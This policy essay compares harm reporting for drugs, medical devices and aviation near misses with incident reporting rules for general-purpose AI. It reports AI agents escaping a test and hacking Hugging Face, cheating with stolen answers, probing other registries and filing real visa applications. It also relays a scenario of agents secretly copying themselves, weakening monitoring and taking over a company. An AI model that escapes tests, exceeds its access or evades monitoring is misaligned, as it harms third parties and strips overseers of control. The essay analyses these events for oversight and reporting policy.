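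This counter-reply is weaker if the visible and hidden flaws have the same cause, because repairing that cause also removes dangers that nobody has yet encountered. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn insulation on a wire near a leaky coolant pipe, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

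Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies cannot do the same, because nobody understands the models well enough to find the cause. Companies instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Flattery, for example, was still a problem in AI models months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Christiano is more optimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and thinks Yudkowsky is poorly informed about it. If researchers can trace a failure to its cause, early failures will be far more useful.

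Developers may also have little commercial reason to look for these failures. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder for science.

### Will anyone act on a warning?

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a 91-page report on the attack. Shortly afterwards, in August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the attack was a major warning and might be the last warning. According to Platformer, Cotra's account helped renew debate about slowing AI development.

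The agents had not tried very hard to hide from people, though Cotra thought they easily could have. Later agents might hide better, and companies might play down what they found. She expected that within about six months, agents would be able to secretly run copies of themselves inside an AI company. Those copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, until they controlled the company and the systems it built. Cotra did not predict a takeover within six months, but she wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to one, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. This was an impression, and she did not offer a way to measure it.

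The opposite reading is that people acted on the warning. The blogger Scott Alexander collects the evidence in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026). OpenAI said it had deactivated the experimental model involved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had paused training, though he did not say how widely. By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Alexander now thinks that most people ignore an obvious danger only until it arrives, which gives humanity "a few extra chances along the way". He does not expect this to work against a real superintelligence, which would try to avoid giving useful warnings.

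Alexander also responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks was reassured by the limited damage. He argues that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain, and people who know how hurricanes develop should not take this as a sign that the storm will be mild. The comparison holds if AI failures are likely to grow as models improve, but it would not apply to a flaw that developers had found and removed.

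Outside the companies, the response was weaker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. When Altman visited Congress in August, he said he was open to mandatory testing before release, but reporters' accounts in *AI #179 Part 2* mention few questions about the attack. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's pause binds other companies.

People may also draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies argue that they must move even faster to build defences. They also note that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. Hugging Face's chief executive promoted the idea that the July attack showed the value of open-weight models, because one had helped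 the company analyse what happened. Alexander points out that this model only examined the records afterwards and did not identify the attacker.

The summer's events support the claim that some serious failures become visible before they are irreversible, but they do not show that the next one will be visible in time. So far, the clearest action has been one company's treatment of its own model.

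### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to five points on which evidence could favour one side or the other:

- Reporting: Surveillance looks stronger if independent checks of AI companies' records find that most serious failures had already reached someone outside the company. It looks weaker if the checks turn up many that nobody had reported, especially failures that companies knew about.
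- Telling harm from chance: It would help the case for surveillance if investigators could reliably link rare or delayed harms to a particular model, as doctors linked thalidomide to an unusual injury. The critics gain if the harms mostly look like a slight increase in common problems, or if nobody knows the exposure.
- Speed: The test is whether a remedy takes effect before a more capable model can turn a near miss into an irreversible failure. Gradual progress and remedies within days or weeks would favour surveillance, while sudden jumps in capability or remedies that take years would favour Yudkowsky and Soares.
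- Concealment: Researchers can deliberately give models hidden aims and ask investigators who don't know about them to find them. Steady success, even with models that know they are being tested, would favour surveillance. If stronger models hid their aims better and investigators found them less often, that would favour the critics.
- Reach of the remedy: Surveillance is more useful if developers can correct or shut down every dangerous copy, including any that someone has stolen. If copies of capable models keep running where no developer or regulator can reach them, the critics are right that finding a failure may not be enough to stop it.

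## How many harms from drugs, devices and aircraft get reported

Regulators still rely heavily on spontaneous reports to detect harm from drugs. Doctors, pharmacists and patients send in these reports when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. The usual estimate, from a 2006 review, is that they report about 6% of such harms, but the true share varies widely between drugs, reactions and countries.

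### From the patient to the database

Suppose a patient in Germany develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new drug. If her doctor blames a virus, alcohol or one of her other pills, there will probably be no report. If the doctor suspects the new drug, they can report it to the manufacturer, a professional commission or the national regulator. The patient can also report it herself.

In the European Union, a drug manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction has 15 days to report it. "Serious" covers deaths, life-threatening reactions, hospital stays, permanent disability, birth defects and other medically important conditions. American rules also set a 15-day limit, for reactions that are both serious and unexpected. Both limits run from the day the company learns of the reaction, so they don't cover the weeks a doctor may spend deciding whether to report it.

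The report then goes into EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database, with the reaction coded in a standard medical vocabulary so that different words for the same symptom count together. Analysts search this database and a global one, VigiBase, for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often.

Other countries have similar systems. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide. In the United States, doctors and patients report through a programme called MedWatch. Their reports went into a database called FAERS until March 2026, when the Adverse Event Monitoring System replaced it. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that companies' duty to submit reports has not changed. The new system makes reports easier to find but does not by itself increase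 their number.

Some reports contain too little information to be useful. To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, an investigator needs to know how soon the reaction followed the first dose. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Catalan study in which 17.5% of 824 reports on serious reactions lacked this information. In Brazil, only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough to assess the cause. Japanese researchers rated about three quarters of more than 8,000 reports as well documented, but the studies used different standards, so they are hard to compare.

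### Measuring what never arrives

To measure under-reporting, researchers need to find the harms independently. They closely monitor a group of patients in a hospital or general practice, then check how many of the reactions they found also appear in the reporting system.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, so the share of reactions reported varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%.

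In five studies of general practice, doctors reported a larger share of serious reactions than of reactions overall. The median under-reporting rate was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. But in five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

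Close monitoring also misses some reactions, so the true rate of under-reporting may be higher than these figures. But the figures may also overstate the problem, because many of the missing reports concern mild, familiar side effects, such as upset stomachs, and regulators lose little without them.

That excuse does not apply to toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Aung and colleagues cite a Canadian study that identified 674 episodes over six years, of which only about 27 (4%) had reached the national monitoring programme. Reporting rates were much higher at some Australian hospitals. Staff at one had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. In a study of several hospitals, staff had reported 44% of 222 cases of anaphylaxis caused by antimicrobial drugs, though those reports went to the hospitals' own systems.

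Newer papers often repeat the 2006 estimate instead of measuring under-reporting again. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, suspect that most of the old studies are out of date because the rules have changed and reports have multiplied. Their data give little reason to think that the reporting of serious harms has improved. From 2012 to 2020, Germany had between 2.9 and 3.4 serious reports a year for every 10,000 patients with an outpatient prescription, and in 2021 it had 2.5. Unless serious reactions became rarer, doctors and patients reported no larger a share of them in 2021 than in 2012.

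### Fifty cases, three reports

Suppose 500,000 people take a drug that seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and that 6% of the cases lead to a report:

500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50 cases

50 × 0.06 = 3 reports

Three reports is only the average. If each of the 50 cases has an independent 6% chance of leading to a report, the regulator has about a 4.5% chance (0.94^50) of receiving none and about a 42% chance of receiving two or fewer.

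William McBride also had three cases of thalidomide injury, but he had delivered all three babies himself within five weeks. In this example, three doctors in different towns would probably each see one patient, and only the regulator could connect the cases. It would have to pick them out from all its other reports.

The regulator also can't easily estimate the number of people harmed from three reports. Three reports would represent about 17 cases if 18% of cases were reported, but 150 if only 2% were. Both rates are within the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates.

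The reporting rate for delayed harms may be even lower than 6%. A doctor who treated a young woman for vaginal cancer in the 1960s had no obvious reason to ask what drugs her mother had taken during pregnancy.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on how many people use the drug and how often they report harm, as well as on how dangerous it is:

reports = exposure × rate of harm × share reported

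Publicity can quickly change the share of cases that get reported. Suppose a television programme about the drug in the example raises that share from 6% to 60%. The regulator would then receive 30 reports instead of three, although the drug still harms 50 people. A competing drug with the same number of users might harm 100 people and get no publicity. At 6% reporting it would produce six reports, so it would look five times safer than the first drug when it was twice as dangerous. Publicity can also prompt people to report old cases all at once, or to blame the drug for illnesses it did not cause.

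A change in the rules can have the same effect. In Germany, reports per 10,000 patients with a prescription more than doubled, from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Dubrall and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a European rule, fully in force from November 2017, that required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions as well. The increase is therefore weak evidence that medicines became more harmful. Reports of non-serious reactions rose from about 4,800 in 2012 to about 52,000 in 2020, and most of the growth came from patients.

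Reports can also fall because attention shifts away from a product. Reporting on drugs other than vaccines fell in Germany in 2021. Researchers have suggested that doctors were short of time during the pandemic or prioritized reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and patients may also have seen their doctors less often. A fall in reports is therefore weak evidence that a product has become safer.

### Why people do not report

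In 1976, the British drug-safety specialist William Inman described doctors' reasons for not reporting adverse reactions as "seven deadly sins", including complacency, fear and indifference. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an expanded version of Inman's list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries.

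Ignorance came up in 56 of the studies. Some health workers did not recognise a reaction, did not know where to send a report, or thought that only serious or unexpected reactions needed to be reported. Lethargy, which includes lack of time and forgetfulness, came up in 55. On average, about 38% of respondents in the relevant studies cited ignorance and 33% cited lethargy.

Complacency appeared in 30 studies, where health workers usually believed that any drug on the market must be safe and that its serious side effects are already well documented. Even a trial with no serious side effects cannot justify that belief, by the rule of three. Health workers in 29 studies feared looking foolish if they reported only a suspicion. But spontaneous reporting is designed to collect suspicions, and a doctor who waits for proof may need evidence that only other doctors' reports could provide.

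The hospital studies and the Canadian skin cases suggest that what doctors intend to report is a poor guide to what they do report. In one survey cited by Aung and colleagues, 81% of doctors said they would report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug. The most common reasons for not reporting were that the reaction was already well known (76%) or too trivial (71%). These choices seem sensible, and if doctors acted on them, regulators would receive most of the reports they need to detect new dangers.

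Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies of the subject, and ignorance was a reason in ten of them. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job. Patients have been able to report directly in Australia since 1964 and throughout the European Union since 2012. In Germany, they submitted about half of all reports between 2018 and 2021, but about 87% of their reports concerned non-serious reactions. Patients can describe how a reaction affects daily life in more detail than doctors do, but their reports contain less clinical information.

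### What has been tried

García-Abeijon and colleagues describe several studies in which lectures or workshops temporarily increased reporting, so they recommend repeating the sessions. Payment also increased reporting, as did electronic forms, including links and tools built into the software that doctors already use. Some health workers said that personal feedback encouraged them to report. A doctor who never hears back may assume that nobody read the report.

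Electronic forms look like the most practical of these remedies, because they make every report less work, while training helps only if people remember it. Payment might bring in many reports of little value unless the regulator paid only for certain kinds. None of these measures helps much if the doctor never suspects that the drug caused the harm. It is also discouraging that García-Abeijon and colleagues found much the same attitudes as in their earlier review, published in 2009.

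Another option is to make reporting a legal or professional duty. German doctors' professional code already requires them to report, and their reporting rate was about the same in 2021 as before 2017. They might report even less without the duty, but such a duty is hard to enforce when nobody else knows that a doctor suspected anything.

### Medical devices

Health workers are often the first to see a device fail. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 studies of how they respond. About 94% of respondents agreed that reporting makes patients safer, and 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. These figures suggest that fewer than two in five of those who had seen an adverse event had ever reported one. The share of events reported could be much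 lower, since someone who had seen ten and reported one would still count as having reported.

All but one of the studies came from India, which started its national device-safety programme only in 2015, and about 42% of respondents did not know it existed. The results may therefore not apply to countries with older systems. The exception came from Saudi Arabia. Another study there, *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* (2019), found a similar problem in one hospital. Two thirds of the hospital's intensive-care nurses had experienced technical faults or errors in using devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system.

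Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the US FDA's medical device database, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. A manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. For some events, it has five working days. MAUDE also receives reports about devices that use AI.

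*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies met the 30-day deadline. The study covered 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, and compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the report arrived. Companies sent 71% of the reports on time and about 14% late. The remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates.

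BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, and two thirds of those arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The late reports covered 1,004 deaths and about 198,000 injuries.

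Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. More than half of the late reports involved three manufacturers and 13 devices, so the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by enforcing the deadline against a few companies. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why the reports were late or whether the delay had harmed anyone. They also had to rely on the manufacturers' own dates and could not count reports that companies never sent.

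Even a report filed on time is useless until someone reads it. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) cites a government review which found that, from 2003 to 2007, the FDA documented a review within 60 days for far fewer than half of device reports. The paper also describes a failed 2016 bill in Congress that would have required individual doctors to report device failures, as hospitals and manufacturers already must.

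It is also hard to work out how many people have a given device. American insurance claims list a standard code for each prescription drug that a pharmacy dispenses, but claims and health records do not consistently identify which model of implant a patient received.

### Near misses in aviation

A pilot who reports a near miss may be admitting to a mistake for which they could lose their licence. NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds, is designed to deal with this problem.

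The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA chose NASA to run the new system, which opened in April 1976, because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents.

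In return for a report, the FAA offers limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets the conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
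- The pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroys the original. If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, they pointed out that an aeronautical chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

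The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. By April 2026, it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Anyone in aviation can report, including mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers, but airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than half of the February reports.

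These numbers do not show how safe flying is. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends, because nobody knows what share of near misses they cover, and that share differs between groups. Nobody investigates the reports, apart from those that lead to alerts. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The public database is not a representative sample either, because expert reviewers select what goes into it. In 2018 they chose about 7% of reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The total number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

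NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so its reports help only if someone else acts on them. Even plentiful evidence can fail to prompt action, as it did before an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024 in which helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport, or about 13 a day. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal.

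*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the FAA did not adequately analyse the close encounters, act on them in time or follow up on recommendations from local controllers. The army took little part in safety reporting systems and had not noticed that its helicopters routinely flew above their permitted altitude. Board members heard at an NTSB hearing that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Some close calls may therefore have gone unreported, but the 15,214 on record were enough to show the danger.

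## Whether failures of general-purpose AI would be reported

AI companies can legally choose not to disclose many serious failures. Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on journalists, and legal duties to report are new and generally apply only after someone has suffered severe harm.

### Where the public databases get their entries

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone and held 1,365 records when researchers analysed it in 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news headlines about AI from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, say the entries in such collections are typically news events. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) also found that the few independent databases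 rely mainly on the press and other public reports.

A failure therefore usually has to interest a journalist before it is counted, which favours failures that are dramatic, funny or easy to show in a screenshot. The flattering version of GPT-4o was all of these, and OpenAI noticed the problem because so many users posted examples. Dai and colleagues contrast this with failures that affect few people or are dull to read about, such as those of a tool that drafts doctors' notes and tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. No single correction to those notes would make the news, but a hospital could find the pattern by comparing its doctors' corrections.

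The number of entries is also hard to interpret. One entry concerns New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, rather than a particular error by the software. A rise in entries might mean that AI is failing more often, that more people are using it, or that newspapers have become more interested in it.

Dai and colleagues propose something closer to the American system for vaccines. Users of a particular AI product would report bad experiences with it, and someone would search the reports for patterns and act on them. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Anthropic's tool Clio groups users' conversations to reveal unexpected uses of its model Claude, but it samples all conversations rather than collecting complaints.

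### Who must report what

The term "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Lawmakers have since put several definitions into practice.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority |
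| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another public safety agency |
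| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test advanced AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds; a White House task force demands immediate disclosure | NIST, NSA and CISA |

"High-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how these systems perform after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the European Commission has drafted guidance. Under the draft, a business that sees a serious incident with a high-risk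 system it uses should tell the provider within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm. Where a sector already has equivalent rules, as with medical devices, the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, so an injury caused by an AI device is reported through the existing system for medical devices.

These two duties have little practical effect yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, no system is formally high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73.

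Article 55 already applies, and it matters more for chatbots and agents because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and in serious cases to request a recall. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transitional period. The unit with these powers had 36 people in July, The Next Web reported.

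California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) counts four categories in it. Three require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, if several other conditions are also met. A report needs little more than the date and a short summary. California exempts these reports from its public records law but must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

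AI developers have to report very little to the authorities. Drug companies, by contrast, must report suspected reactions to their drugs, and pilots can report events in which nobody was hurt.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several steps the US federal government took in October 2026. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a disclosure process. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, which uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI.

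NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or on how freely it can act without human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count, because the agencies treat them as instructed. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

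An episode that Anthropic itself disclosed in October shows how broad the first definition is. Its staff had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. The episode looks like a control incident, but the state laws would probably not have required a report because nobody was hurt.

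### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office when its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Arnold and Llerena, who wrote soon after the attack, show how a lawyer could reach that conclusion. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three categories that require harm. The remaining category would apply only if the breach met all of these conditions:

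- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did bypass their restrictions and try to complete the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts at the time did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This was arguably true, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company.
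- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do.

Each condition is uncertain, and requiring all three makes a report much less likely. If each had an independent 60% chance of being met, all three would be met only about 22% of the time. The rule also requires companies to determine too early whether a model was deceptive. That might take a long investigation, and the purpose of a report is to tell the authorities there is something to investigate.

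Several people involved with the law now want it changed. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and a broader bill, SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 before signing SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that can produce evidence for later rules, but they too think California must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

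The EU's rules worked better in this case, partly because the Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. The Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The Act may leave at least two gaps. It regulates models that a company has put on the European market, but the July breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the duty to report did not apply. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a near miss may not count.

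Another case shows how much depends on how a company interprets "serious". In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The company also had not reported an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

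OpenAI had therefore formally reported one of these three incidents to the EU by mid-September. That proportion can't be compared with the 6% estimate for drug reactions, because nobody knows how many other incidents there were, and the law may not have required reports on the other two. But the company decides whether an incident is serious, and it would also have to explain the incident to a regulator. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

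In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The US federal definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, since it includes incidents during testing and doesn't require harm to outsiders, but it is part of guidance that companies are free to ignore.

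### Checking 480 incidents against the rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out how often companies do what such rules describe. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, which left 480. A program searched the published accounts of each incident for words that suggested monitoring, notification, correction or withdrawal. The researchers used the results to code the incidents against nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary NIST framework.

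There was no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 in 77.1% of the 480 incidents. Among the incidents to which Article 73 would apply, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

These figures do not show that the companies broke the law. Mumtaz and colleagues coded the incidents against the Act's provisions, but many happened before the Act applied. A news story might also leave out that a company had reported confidentially to a regulator or had been monitoring its product. And if a company finds a failure and quietly fixes it, the incident probably never enters the database, so the share of failures that companies detect themselves could be much higher than 5%.

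Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between the two groups. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, but only 5.3% of the others. They warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they used the way an incident was detected as one of their indicators of compliance. This made a large gap almost certain, so the gap is poor evidence that monitoring makes companies follow the other rules.

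The study is more convincing on how failures become public, because that finding does not depend on a legal judgement. It also fits what happened in 2026. In September, the AI governance think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government testers. Even where reporting was mandatory, it added little to what the public knew.

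### What GovAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
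6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to see more of what happens before release, because developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards. A law that applies only from release would not cover that period.

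Better ways of tracing AI agents to their developers would help victims. Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible. If OpenAI had stayed silent, a law requiring developers to report would have done little for Hugging Face, and investigators would have had to identify the developer some other way.

A broader duty to report would produce many more reports. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a narrow list of harms for this reason, and agents that run millions of tasks could produce many minor near misses. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report only the most severe incidents immediately and cover many of the others in periodic reports. When an urgent report would distract engineers from containing a failure, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. This seems workable for a handful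 of frontier developers if the agency has enough experts to read what they send. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to investigate, since nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter.

### Candid reports and the courts

A useful report would describe what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same facts could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. OpenAI, for example, already faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. The company says the suit is without merit, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

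The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This offers limited reassurance, because a plaintiff does not need an admission if the report contains damaging facts. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies may face civil claims from users as well as fines.

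*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that regulators protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. If the system is voluntary, the paper suggests that each company pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as it takes part in good faith.

The argument for a safe harbour is that regulators and other developers cannot learn from a failure they never hear about. The main objection is that a company could harm people and escape the consequences by reporting the harm first. Aviation's limited immunity avoids much of this problem because it excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reported a near miss and still let Hugging Face sue over a real attack. Lawmakers could also keep the report out of court but let plaintiffs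 obtain the underlying logs. Victims would lose little, because without that protection the company might have written a much less candid report.

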